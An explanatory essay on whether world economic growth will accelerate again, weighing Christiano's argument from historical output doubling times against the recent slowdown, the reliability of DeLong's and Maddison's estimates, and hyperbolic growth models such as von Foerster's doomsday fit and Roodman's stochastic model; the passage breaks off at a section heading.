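# Will economic growth accelerate again? Extrapolating the long record of output doublings against extrapolating the recent slowdown

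## What is the argument that growth will speed up again?

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Economists' rough estimates for the distant past suggest that for most of history growth was too slow to notice within a lifetime. In the first millennium, output took about a thousand years to double. By the early 1970s it was doubling in about fifteen years, but growth has since slowed, and doubling now takes around twenty years or more. Whether growth holds steady, slows further or speeds up again matters for most long-run questions. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which examines the premodern record, gives climate change, competition between great powers and the risks from AI as examples.

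Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), made the case for growth speeding up again in a short blog post, *Hyperbolic growth*. He starts with a list of doubling times, the number of years each successive doubling of world output took, counting from the year 0. The figures come from estimates that the economist Brad DeLong assembled in 2006, which Christiano believed to be roughly right. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from his doubling times.

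| Years to double | Doubling ends in | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1000 | 0.07% |
| 600 | 1570 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 1765 | 0.35% |
| 100 | 1860 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 1900 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 1940 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1960 | 3.5% |
| 15 | 1975 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 1995 | 3.5% |
| more than 20 | unfinished when he wrote | below 3.5% |

From this list he concludes that "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing", in spite of the last two rows.

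The post probably dates from 2017. Christiano wrote it after 2015, since the doubling that began in 1995 had already lasted more than twenty years. The first comment cites a PwC report from February 2017 and quotes a passage written before Intel's 2018 chips came out. The text may be a little older than the post, because he first published it on Facebook.

### Doubling times, exponential growth and hyperbolic growth

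A doubling time is another way to state a growth rate. An economy that produces 100 and grows by 3.5% a year produces 103.5 after one year, about 107 after two, and 199 after twenty, so its doubling time is about twenty years. To double in ten years, it would have to grow by 7.2% a year; in five, by 15%; in one, by 100%. The exact yearly rate for a doubling time of T years is 2^(1/T) − 1. For slow growth, dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years. This works well at 3.5%, where it gives 20 years, but badly at 100%, where it gives 0.7 years instead of one.

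Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. David Roodman, in an essay for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, distinguishes this from the common use of "exponential" for anything that grows alarmingly fast. In his example, the number of people carrying a virus doubles every week, so the growth rate stays at 100% a week. Similarly, an economy that produces 100 and doubles every twenty years reaches 200 in year 20, 400 in year 40 and 800 in year 60.

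Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. If that fraction is one half, an economy that grows from 100 in year 0 to 200 in year 20 reaches 400 in year 30, 800 in year 35 and 1,600 in year 37.5. The doubling times 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on add up to 40, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 40. Such a date is called a finite-time singularity. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the date is best read as the point by which the model must have failed. Any other fixed fraction below one also produces a singularity at some finite date.

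The historical version of the idea, which Garfinkel calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, is that from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate of the world economy tended to rise in proportion to the economy's size. An economy twice as large would grow twice as fast and need about half the time for its next doubling, which is the case with a ratio of one half.

Hyperbolic growth is deceptive to live through because nearly all of the change comes at the end. The Slate Star Codex blog post *1960* (2019) describes the singularity as the moment when the doubling time reaches zero. In its example, a world of 100 million people in the year 1 takes a thousand years to double its population, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. By 1750 the population is only 800 million, yet the singularity is about 250 years away. World population followed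 a similar course for a time. According to ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013), each doubling in the second millennium took half as long as the previous one.

Christiano's list of output doublings follows the pattern loosely. From the doubling that took 1,000 years to the one that took 15, each took on average about 55% as long as the one before, but the ratio varied widely. A doubling that took 600 years was followed by one that took 200, while two consecutive doublings took 40 years each. If the average ratio had held after 1975, the next doubling would have taken about eight years, but it took twenty.

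The literature calls what a resumed acceleration would lead to "explosive growth". Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines it as GWP growth above 30% a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, considers a change of similar size, asking whether AI could speed growth up about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution once did. At 30% a year, output doubles in a little over two and a half years, so "explosive growth" means nearly the same thing as Christiano's phrase, a world economy "doubling every few years".

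### The steps of the argument

Christiano does not number his premises, and the post is short enough that a reader can miss how many there are.

He begins by noting that doubling times fell from a thousand years to fifteen, a factor of almost seventy. Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that growth rates rose a great deal. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses the same DeLong series but follows it further back into prehistory, finds growth rates that span five orders of magnitude and concludes that a constant rate is a poor model of the past. Anyone who expects today's rate to last indefinitely therefore expects growth to behave differently than it has over the long record.

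The next premise, that the rise was gradual, matters more to the argument and is easier to attack. If growth had jumped just once, around 1800, there would be no tendency to resume, so Christiano needs the Industrial Revolution to be part of a longer process. Daniel Kokotajlo later took a test that Christiano had proposed for future growth and applied it to the past. He looked for any time when world output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled within four times as many. He found two cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not count as a jump by this test, which supports Christiano's view. But the test is lenient, since it lets the growth rate quadruple between one doubling and another. It also depends on estimates for early centuries that may be smooth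 only because the data are too sparse to show fluctuations. Garfinkel, who distrusts those estimates, considers a one-off transition at least as consistent with the evidence.

Growth accelerated gradually but unevenly, and Christiano proposes measuring its history in doublings of output instead of calendar years. In calendar time, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are brief interruptions in long stagnation. But they and the rapid acceleration around them make up about half of history when it is measured in doublings, with slower acceleration making up the rest. Rapid and slower acceleration then both look fairly common, so the forty years of slowing growth before he wrote look like one more slow period and are no reason to think that the whole process has ended.

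But measuring time in doublings instead of years also gives the slowdown more weight. It covers forty of the two thousand years in his list, or 2%, but nearly two of the ten rows, about a fifth of the record. The other rows also contain no true precedent for it. The doublings that ended in 1900 and 1940 show that acceleration can stall for a while, but before 1975 no doubling in the list took longer than the one before it. The first commenter under the post raised a similar objection.

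Christiano's post stands out mainly for its premise that forecasting more of the same is no less speculative than forecasting faster growth. Christiano grants that "this kind of curve extrapolation is speculative" when used to predict faster growth, but argues that assuming forty years of slowing will go on indefinitely also extends a curve, and a much shorter one. People tend to regard more of the same as the cautious forecast because they have lived through the slowdown, which "just makes it feel more like common sense".

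This is a good reply to someone who thinks that extrapolating the slowdown needs no defence, but it does not by itself favour acceleration. If neither trend deserves more weight by default, a reader may reasonably end up unsure. AI Impacts ends its analysis there, calling it "unclear" whether long-run acceleration or recent stagnation deserves more weight. Knowing why growth sped up and then slowed could settle the matter, because a short trend is the better guide if the causes of the long one no longer operate. AI Impacts raises this possibility too. If past acceleration came from growing population, then falling birth rates would make a profound slowdown likely, although machines that can replace human labour might change that.

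Christiano mentions causes only once, just after his forecast, when he writes that renewed acceleration fits his view of technologies that were then progressing rapidly, "especially computing hardware, AI, robotics, and energy". He doesn't estimate how much any of these would add to output. His argument rests mostly on the historical growth curve, with this remark as a consistency check.

### A few doublings from now

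A thought experiment in Christiano's post shows how the curve yields a date. Imagine someone in 10,000 BC who wants to predict when people will reach space, cure some disease or automate fishing. Christiano claims that it hardly matters which, because a forecaster who simply estimates the date of the Industrial Revolution will be right to within a few per cent. For space travel, a guess of 1800 would have missed the first human spaceflight, in 1961, by a little over 1% of the time elapsed since 10,000 BC. Christiano adds that the date of the Industrial Revolution was itself fairly predictable in 10,000 BC. The world economy was then doubling every 4,000 years, and "a few doublings from now" would have been a decent guess.

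He makes the same guess for the present. To predict when an ambitious technology will arrive, he suggests estimating when the world economy will double every few years. He expects that within "a few doublings", something like 20 to 80 years, which is one to four doublings at twenty years each. A weakness of the thought experiment is that it takes a success known only in hindsight and assumes that a similar revolution lies ahead. It illustrates how a forecaster could use the long curve, but adds no evidence that the curve will continue.

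Christiano illustrated the idea with a possible schedule. World output doubles over the 20 years to 2025, then over 10 years to 2035, 5 years to 2040, 2 years to 2042, one year to 2043, and six months to June 2043. Growth would average 7.2% a year from 2025 to 2035, 15% over the next five years, and 41% over the two after that, when it would pass the threshold for explosive growth. Between 2025 and the middle of 2043, output would grow 32-fold. If doubling times kept halving from there, the singularity would fall at the start of 2044.

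Christiano did not offer these dates as a prediction, and wrote that he had "little idea" whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. A 2075 start would make every date fifty years later, so the five-year doubling would end in 2090. That is still within 80 years of when he was writing, so the schedule is consistent with the range of 20 to 80 years. Such a wide range also makes the claim slow to test. A decade of ordinary growth after 2025 would rule out the schedule as written, but not the claim that growth will "eventually" accelerate.

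Christiano uses "smart money" to mean the side a well-informed bettor would favor, but he doesn't give a probability. He isn't describing what investors pay for shares or bonds, or the consensus among economists. Magnus Vinding points out in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that economists' long-range projections generally show growth declining.

There are three alternatives to his expectation. Some people expect steady growth, and can cite Davidson's observation that output per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Others, including Vinding (2017) and the economist Thomas Philippon, expect growth to keep slowing. Vinding thinks in *The future of growth* that physical limits must end exponential growth, while Philippon models productivity as rising by fixed amounts instead of fixed percentages, so growth rates converge to zero. The third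 alternative is a jump to a new growth mode, a long period with its own roughly constant doubling time, like the farming and industrial eras. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* discusses such separate modes as the main alternative to one smooth acceleration.

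## How reliable is the list of doubling times?

Christiano dates his figures to 2006, but they are older. DeLong's *Estimating World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) includes a table of world output from prehistory to the year 2000. Repeatedly doubling its figure for the year 1000 reproduces Christiano's end dates to within about two years. DeLong wrote in his introduction to a reprint of the paper, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), that it was time for an update because his thinking on many of the issues had changed.

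DeLong built the table by multiplying world population by average income. The population figures come from the economist Michael Kremer, who estimated that the world had 170 million people in the year 1, 265 million in 1000, 425 million in 1500 and 900 million in 1800. DeLong observed that nearly all long-run population estimates agree with one another, but added that this doesn't make them correct (researchers still dispute the numbers before 1500). For incomes between 1820 and 1992, he used the reconstructions of Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose database most long-run work relies on, but he needed another method for earlier incomes.

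### Output before 1820

DeLong inferred the earlier incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. He assumed that the same relationship held in earlier centuries, so if population grew 0.1 points a year faster in one century than in another, he estimated that people in the first were about $117 a year richer. The reasoning is Malthusian. Where most people live close to subsistence, population grows only when they have more than they need to survive, so its growth rate is a clue to their income.

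Population therefore enters the early figures twice, once directly and once through income per person, which DeLong inferred from it. From the year 1 to 1000, population grew by 56% and inferred income per person by 22%. Together they raise output by 91%, which Christiano rounds up to a doubling. On a logarithmic scale, nearly a third of that growth comes from the inferred rise in income per person, which nobody recorded.

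The method also produces a medieval slump. Kremer's estimate of world population rises from 320 million in 1100 to 360 million in 1200, then stays there for a century. Because population stops growing, DeLong's formula cuts income per person by more than a quarter between 1100 and 1300, and output falls by 19%. World output therefore reaches double its year-1 level around 1040, falls back below it, and reaches it again around 1325. The first two doublings took about 1,040 and 540 years if we count from the first crossing, but about 1,320 and 260 years if we count from the second, which makes the 600-year row the least reliable in Christiano's list.

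DeLong tabulated an alternative in which income per person stays flat until 1500, which is close to what Maddison preferred. In this version the slump disappears, and the first three doublings take about 1,150, 460 and 160 years, compared with 1,040, 540 and 190 under DeLong's own method. The individual times differ a good deal, but under either assumption each doubling is much shorter than the one before.

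The 2014 reprint contains some independent evidence on living standards. Skeletons show that adult men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, against 69 inches today, and many had signs of malnutrition and disease. This supports the assumption that people were very poor, but not the century-by-century changes in DeLong's income estimates, since he reports no consistent trend in heights between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age. Judging by heights, flat incomes look at least as plausible as his preferred estimates.

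Later researchers have the same problem. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts his series in 10,000 BC with 4 million people, each with an income of $400, Maddison's figure for subsistence. For early population figures, he quotes the historical demographers McEvedy and Jones, who half-jokingly admit that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

### The allowance for new kinds of goods

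A second decision, how to count new kinds of goods, affects every estimate after 1800. Ordinary output statistics compare the past with the present by valuing past goods at recent prices. This works for bread but poorly for antibiotics or telephones, which did not exist in 1800. The economist William Nordhaus had argued that growth statistics therefore greatly understate the gains of the last two centuries. DeLong agreed, writing that he would be extremely unhappy to keep his income but lose access to every kind of good invented since 1800, although Maddison's method would count him as no worse off.

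To allow for this, he estimated that three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on goods that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods available. If only a quarter of today's goods existed in 1800, that number has grown fourfold, so he multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by four. He called the choice "somewhat" arbitrary and published a second series without the adjustment for readers who found it too large. Christiano used this second series, called "ex-Nordhaus".

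The table spreads the fourfold gain evenly over the two centuries, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing before. DeLong set the two series equal in 1990, and the ex-Nordhaus series grows more slowly after 1800, so its figures for the distant past are higher. It puts output in the year 1 at $69 billion, against $19 billion in his preferred series.

In a comment under *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano explained that he trusted the ex-Nordhaus series more for comparisons with the past and thought it might be more relevant to explosive growth. He also mistakenly described it as showing less growth than reported GDP. The ex-Nordhaus series is built like ordinary GDP, and DeLong's preferred series adds growth on top. Christiano admitted that he had not checked the numbers much and did not know how DeLong had produced them. His choice is still sensible for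 continuing the list to the present, because that requires a series that matches modern GDP figures, which contain no comparable fourfold allowance.

The next table counts doublings in both series from the year 1, assuming steady growth between DeLong's dates.

| Doubling | Ex-Nordhaus: years taken | Ends about | Preferred: years taken | Ends about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,040 | 1041 | 1,040 | 1041 |
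| 2nd | 544 | 1585 | 544 | 1585 |
| 3rd | 188 | 1773 | 188 | 1773 |
| 4th | 90 | 1863 | 63 | 1836 |
| 5th | 41 | 1904 | 41 | 1877 |
| 6th | 37 | 1941 | 26 | 1903 |
| 7th | 20 | 1961 | 29 | 1932 |
| 8th | 15 | 1976 | 21 | 1953 |
| 9th | 21 | 1997 | 13 | 1966 |
| 10th | | | 14 | 1980 |
| 11th | | | 18 | 1998 |

In both columns, doubling times fall from about a thousand years to fifteen or less. The fastest doubling comes in the decades after the Second World War, and growth then slows. This pattern holds however much one values new goods such as antibiotics.

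The choice matters more for how smooth the acceleration looks. In the ex-Nordhaus series, growth rises from 0.6% a year in 1750–1800 to 0.75% in 1800–1850. In the preferred series, it jumps from 0.6% to 1.4%. Much of that jump is an artefact, because DeLong adds the whole 0.7-point adjustment for new kinds of goods from 1800 and none before then. But Christiano's premise that growth rose gradually looks better in the series he picked.

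Unlike his list, the preferred series includes a doubling before 1975 that took longer than the one before it. That doubling ended in 1932 and took 29 years, compared with 26 for the previous one, and growth then sped up again. This could be a precedent for today's slowdown, though three years is a small difference given the quality of the data.

### From 1820 to 1950

Maddison's figures for this period rest on historical records of production and prices, though only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War. He started from a comparison of countries' incomes in 1990 and worked backwards using each country's growth rate, so errors in those rates accumulate over time. In *Rebasing 'Maddison'*, Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues (2018) revised his database by adding direct comparisons of incomes in earlier periods, and found that the two approaches can give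 very different results. For example, Switzerland in 1872 comes out more than 50% richer per person than the United States when working back from a modern comparison, but a third poorer when the historical comparisons are included.

Switzerland is a small part of the world economy, and errors for different countries may partly cancel out. But Bolt and colleagues warn that growth figures become unreliable over long spans, especially across wars, rapid inflation and periods with weak statistics, and all three were common between 1820 and 1950.

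If world output around 1900 was 10% higher than in DeLong's table, the fifth ex-Nordhaus doubling would have ended about six years earlier. The fifth and sixth doublings would then have taken roughly 35 and 43 years instead of 41 and 37. The apparent stall between the 1860s and 1940 could therefore have been a mild slowdown or, if output was instead 10% lower, a continued acceleration. An error of that size could not remove the drop from 188 years to 90 and then to about 40.

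### Since 1950

National statistics are far better for this period, and the main disagreement is over how to add up countries' output. One method converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. The other uses purchasing power parity (PPP), which values all output at common prices. Statistics Times' *World GDP* (2024) gives the International Monetary Fund's projections of world output for 2024 as $110 trillion at market exchange rates and 195 trillion "international dollars" at PPP.

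PPP gives poorer countries more weight than market exchange rates do because, as Bolt and colleagues explain, services and other things that countries cannot easily trade tend to be cheaper where incomes are low. A haircut in a poor country may be as good as one in a rich country, but it adds much less to world output at market exchange rates. The World Bank's long market-rate series, described in Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2025), converts every country's inflation-adjusted output at 2015 exchange rates and does not correct for living costs.

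The weights affect measured world growth whenever rich and poor countries grow at different speeds. Suppose a rich country produces 100 and grows by 2% a year, while a poor one produces 50 at market exchange rates but 100 at PPP and grows by 6%. Their combined output grows by 3.3% a year at market rates and by 4% at PPP. At those rates, it would double in about 21 years by the first measure and in under 18 by the second.

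World Bank figures allow the same comparison for the real world. The Bank's market-rate totals go back to 1960, but its inflation-adjusted PPP totals start in 1990, so the PPP column below uses Maddison's growth rates from 1960 to 1990, taken from DeLong's ex-Nordhaus series. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) also joins World Bank and Maddison data at 1990, but with newer Maddison figures.

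| Doubling since 1960 | PPP | Market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 15 years, to about 1975 | 15 years, to about 1975 |
| 2nd | 23 years, to about 1998 | 22 years, to about 1997 |
| 3rd | 20 years, to about 2018 | 24 years, to about 2021 |

The two columns agree until the late 1990s. After that, the latest doubling was faster than the previous one at PPP but slower at market exchange rates. By 2025 the World Bank's PPP total had reached 180 trillion international dollars, about 23% above where the third doubling ended.

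Measured at PPP from 1950, output doubled in about 15, 17 and then 22 years, and by 2025 a fourth doubling was almost complete after 21 years. Both the doubling times and the averages show that growth at PPP clearly dropped after the early 1970s but has been roughly level since the turn of the century.

| Average growth per year | PPP | Market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 5.2% | 5.1% |
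| 1970–1990 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Other writers' doubling times are consistent with these figures once we account for differences in method. Roodman, using 1990 PPP dollars, has world output doubling in 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Vinding's *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* uses the World Bank's market-rate series, in which the last doubling took 24 years, from 1997 to 2021. Part of the gap comes from the choice of years, since Vinding's period includes the pandemic and Roodman's stops just before it. Part comes from the choice of PPP prices. In the World Bank's current PPP data, output rose by 92% from 2000 to 2019 and took until 2021 to double. But most of the gap comes from using market exchange rates instead of PPP. At market rates, output was 76% higher in 2019 than in 2000, and it was not 92% higher until 2023.

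Vinding also compares average growth above 5.5% a year in 1950–1970 with around 3% today. The first number comes from DeLong's preferred series, which is at PPP and includes the 0.7 points for new kinds of goods. The second is at market exchange rates and doesn't include that allowance. On a consistent basis, at PPP and without the allowance, growth fell from 4.9% in 1950–1970 to 3.5% in 2000–2019, a little over half the slowdown his comparison suggests. Vinding's other comparison, from above 5% in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, doesn't have this problem because it uses the World Bank's market-rate data for both periods.

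PPP is the better choice for extending a historical list because Maddison's and DeLong's figures are already at PPP. Switching to market exchange rates in 1960 changes the unit of measurement partway along the curve. According to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World* (2026), a World Bank series republished by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, output per person at market rates grew by 3.1% a year from 1960 to 1973, 1.4% from 1973 to 2000 and 1.7% from 2000 to 2024. So even at market rates, growth per person has picked up slightly since 2000, but growth in total output kept slowing because population growth slowed.

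Christiano's list ends with a 20-year doubling that finished in 1995, followed by one that had already taken more than 20 years. But Maddison's data stopped in 1992, so DeLong had to project the last few years, and his projection was too high. DeLong's ex-Nordhaus series grows by 3.4% a year from 1990 to 1995, while the World Bank now puts growth in those years at 1.9% at PPP. With the newer figures, the doubling that began in 1975 took 23 years and the next one took 20. At PPP, growth during Christiano's "forty years of slowing growth" fell sharply and then partly recovered. That weakens the case for expecting growth to keep falling, though the recovery is still far from an acceleration.

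His schedule for the future also contains a slip. It begins with a 20-year doubling that ends in 2025, but his list has the previous doubling ending in 1995, which leaves the years from 1995 to 2005 unaccounted for. Christiano may have meant that output would be doubling at a 20-year pace around 2025. The slip does not affect the rest of the schedule, because the later dates are all counted from 2025.

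## What does the curve predict when it is extended?

Christiano set the dates in his schedule by hand, roughly halving the doubling time at each step. Other writers fit an equation to the historical figures and let it supply the dates. Most of them use some version of this one:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is output (or population), dY/dt is its increase per year, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^b. The exponent b measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. When b is zero, growth is exponential. When b is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, as in Garfinkel's statement of the hypothesis. When b is 0.5, an economy must be four times as large to grow twice as fast.

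### From the equation to a date

Collecting the Y terms on one side and integrating gives

Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

where Y₀ is output at the start and t is the number of years since then. If b is positive, Y^(−b) is one divided by a power of output, so it shrinks as output grows, and here it shrinks by the same amount every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, and at that point output is infinite. The wait is Y₀^(−b)/(ab) years. Since aY₀^b is the growth rate at the start, this simplifies to

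years left = 1 / (b × current growth rate)

The relation holds at every later moment too. Solving for output itself gives Y = (ab × years left)^(−1/b).

The shrinking doubling times follow from that last formula. Output doubles when the number of years left falls to r = 2^(−b) times its earlier value. Each doubling therefore takes the same share of the remaining time, and is r times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes D years, all the doublings together take D + Dr + Dr² + … = D/(1 − r) years, which is finite whenever b is above zero.

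Suppose an economy is now growing by 3% a year and b is 0.5. The curve reaches infinite output in 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 66.7, years, and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last.

| Year | Output | Growth rate | Years until the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% | 19.5 |
| 19.5 | 200 | 4.2% | 13.8 |
| 33.3 | 400 | 6.0% | 9.8 |
| 43.1 | 800 | 8.5% | 6.9 |
| 50.0 | 1,600 | 12.0% | 4.9 |
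| 54.9 | 3,200 | 17.0% | 3.5 |

Growth passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth in year 60. Output is then a hundred times its starting level, and 6.7 years remain.

The end date is sensitive to both b and the current growth rate. At 3% growth, the same economy has 83 years left if b is 0.4 and 56 if b is 0.6. At 2% growth, with b at 0.5, it has 100. The average ratio of 55% between doubling times in Christiano's list corresponds to a b of about 0.87, which would leave 38 years at 3% growth.

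### Doomsday on Friday 13 November 2026

The first famous forecast of this kind was for world population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, extended a two-thousand-year trend and predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

In biologists' models, an animal population with unlimited food and no enemies has constant birth and death rates, so it grows exponentially. In a real environment, crowding brings competition, so biologists usually let the growth rate fall as numbers rise. This produces an S-shaped curve that fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes quite well.

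Von Foerster and colleagues reversed this assumption for humans. People can communicate and form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at feeding and protecting its members. In the extreme case, humanity as a whole plays a two-person game against nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, in proportion to N^(1/k), where N is the number of people and 1/k is the exponent b from above. The solution is

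N = K / (years left)^k

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" estimated the constants from 24 figures for world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit put doomsday at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years, with K at 179 billion and k at 0.99. Because k is so close to 1, the predicted population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday. The fitted formula missed the 24 figures by about 7% on average.

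The paper also claims that Charlemagne could have used the method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula gives a plausible population of 200,000 for a million years ago, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

It is hard to say how seriously they meant all this. They were joining a quarrel about population control, and wrote of their great-great-grandchildren that "They will be squeezed to death." They proposed halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Roodman takes the date to be tongue in cheek. But the fit was real, and it gives definite numbers for later years.

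| Middle of | Population from the formula | Actual population | Growth rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | just over 6 billion | 3.8% |
| 2020 | 29 billion | just under 8 billion | 16% |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.06 billion | 29% |

The formula gives about 1.7 trillion people in early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday. Even if doomsday is moved 5.5 years later, the stated margin of error, and the other constants are unchanged, the formula gives 15 billion people in 2020, about twice the actual number.

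The formula's predicted growth rate went wrong much sooner than its predicted total. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula gives only 1.7% for 1968, so for a few years after the paper came out, the population grew faster than predicted. The formula's rate reaches 2.1% around 1980. Actual growth never returned to that rate, so it must have fallen below the curve by then at the latest. Yet twenty years later the predicted total was still only about 14% too high. Because a population total is the sum of all past growth, a prediction of it can stay close for decades after the predicted growth rate has gone wrong.

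The formula did not account for birth rates falling as societies grow richer. Its forecast depended on the link between population size and growth, which had held for about a hundred generations, holding for three more.

### A refit with figures up to 2023

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, revisits the question with newer data in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He calls the choice of 13 November a joke, noting that it was von Foerster's birthday. He plots one divided by world population against time. If population follows a hyperbola with a b of 1, this quantity falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity, so any departure from the hyperbola is easy to see.

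From 10,000 to 3000 BC, population grew roughly exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 every 2,800 years. Growth then accelerated gently. A single curve fits the whole period up to 1700, but its singularity lies in the year 3130. Around 1693 the line becomes four times as steep, and from 1700 to 2000 it runs almost straight towards zero in 2030, close to the date forecast in 1960. After 2000 the points bend away from the line because population grows more slowly than the hyperbola predicts.

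If Yakovenko is right about 1693, the claim about Elizabeth I is wrong. A forecaster who extended his earlier curve in 1700, a century after her death, would have placed the singularity about 1,100 years too late. The hyperbola that ends around 2030 covers three centuries and begins roughly with the Industrial Revolution, to which Yakovenko attributes the change, so nobody could have extrapolated it before then. His result also suggests that even when a curve is fitted to two thousand years or more of data, the last three hundred years may mostly determine its end date.

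Even those three hundred years don't fix the date very well. In 2001, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with three different singularity years. Yakovenko reports that the exponent k came out at 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. A later date can therefore fit about as well as an earlier one, with a larger exponent. Yakovenko prefers 2030 because it is the only one of the three he could reconcile with the figures since 2000.

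To do that he adds a cutoff:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Here t is the calendar year and C is 263 billion. Centuries before 2030, the formula is almost identical to the old hyperbola. Near 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion in that year. Yakovenko justifies this 32-year cutoff, which corresponds to a shortest growth time of 64 years, by arguing that population cannot keep changing ever faster once the timescale of change has shrunk to about one human lifetime.

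His formula fits the recent figures, but its forecast is weak. The curve is symmetrical around a peak in 2030, so population would fall to 5.8 billion by 2062 only because it was that size 32 years before the peak. The United Nations' central projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s. The formula's maximum, 8.23 billion, is also very close to the 8.06 billion people alive in 2023. If population has grown by even 0.8% a year since then, it passed that maximum early in 2026, four years before the predicted peak.

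The forecast depends on the choice of cutoff. In the 1990s the physicist Sergei Kapitza applied a similar cutoff to the yearly increase in population instead of to population itself, and in his formula population levels off and never declines. Yakovenko rejects the formula because it needs a turning point earlier than 2030. But both men started from the same hyperbola, which shows only that something must interrupt the trend before the singularity. It doesn't determine whether a plateau, a slow decline or a collapse comes next.

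### Output, with randomness added

Output has kept accelerating for longer than population. The most thorough attempt to extend the output curve is Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind his Open Philanthropy essay. He preferred output to population because he considers it a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. His main series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

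Von Foerster's curve is smooth, and any departure from it counts as measurement error. But real shocks have lasting effects. In a hyperbolic process, a plague or war that shrinks the economy also slows its growth afterwards, so later developments are delayed. They would come sooner if somebody invented the wheel a thousand years early. Roodman wanted a model in which chance events change the later course of history in this way.

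His other reason was technical, because the figures in his series are unevenly spaced. The first two are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. Earlier work, including Kremer's on population, modeled the growth between each figure and the next, adding one random error per interval. That rule is inconsistent when the intervals vary, because two five-year steps, each with its own shock, don't add up to one ten-year step of the same form. Roodman instead used stochastic calculus, borrowed from finance, to add a tiny random shock at every instant, so the same rule covers intervals of any length. When he tested both methods on artificial histories for which he had set b himself, the older method's estimates scattered nearly three times as widely around the true value as his did.

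His equation is the one at the start of this section with two additions:

dY = (sY^(1+b) + δY)dt + random shocks

The first term is the hyperbolic part, which he interprets as output reinvested in the sources of further output. The second term lets those sources wear out or grow at a constant rate. He chose the formula for the typical size of the shocks, which depends on Y and b, because it makes the equation solvable. He warns that this choice may make history look more or less random than it was.

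Roodman estimates b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output would take about 68% as long as the last. Among simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC, output explodes by 3000 BC in one and still has not exploded by AD 5000 in others. For histories that start from the actual output of 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047.

Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not certain. Starting from 2019, however, the chance in his model that output never explodes is only 1 in 10^69. This figure assumes that the model's equation is true, so it doesn't measure how confident anyone should be about the real economy.

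The plus or minus 16 years that Roodman attaches to 2047 reflects how precisely the data fix the model's median date, and doesn't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong. If he adds rough figures going back to a million BC, the median becomes 2041. If he also uses yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950, it becomes 2060. Scaling the older figures down or up to allow for their uncertainty changes the median only to 2050 or 2043.

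Using yearly rather than ten-yearly figures lowers b from 0.55 to 0.43 in the series that starts in 10,000 BC. Roodman mildly prefers the ten-yearly figures because yearly ones contain booms and recessions that cancel out, which could bias b downwards. That concern is reasonable, but yearly figures also record the slowdown in more detail, and his preferred version gives that detail less weight.

### The surprise test

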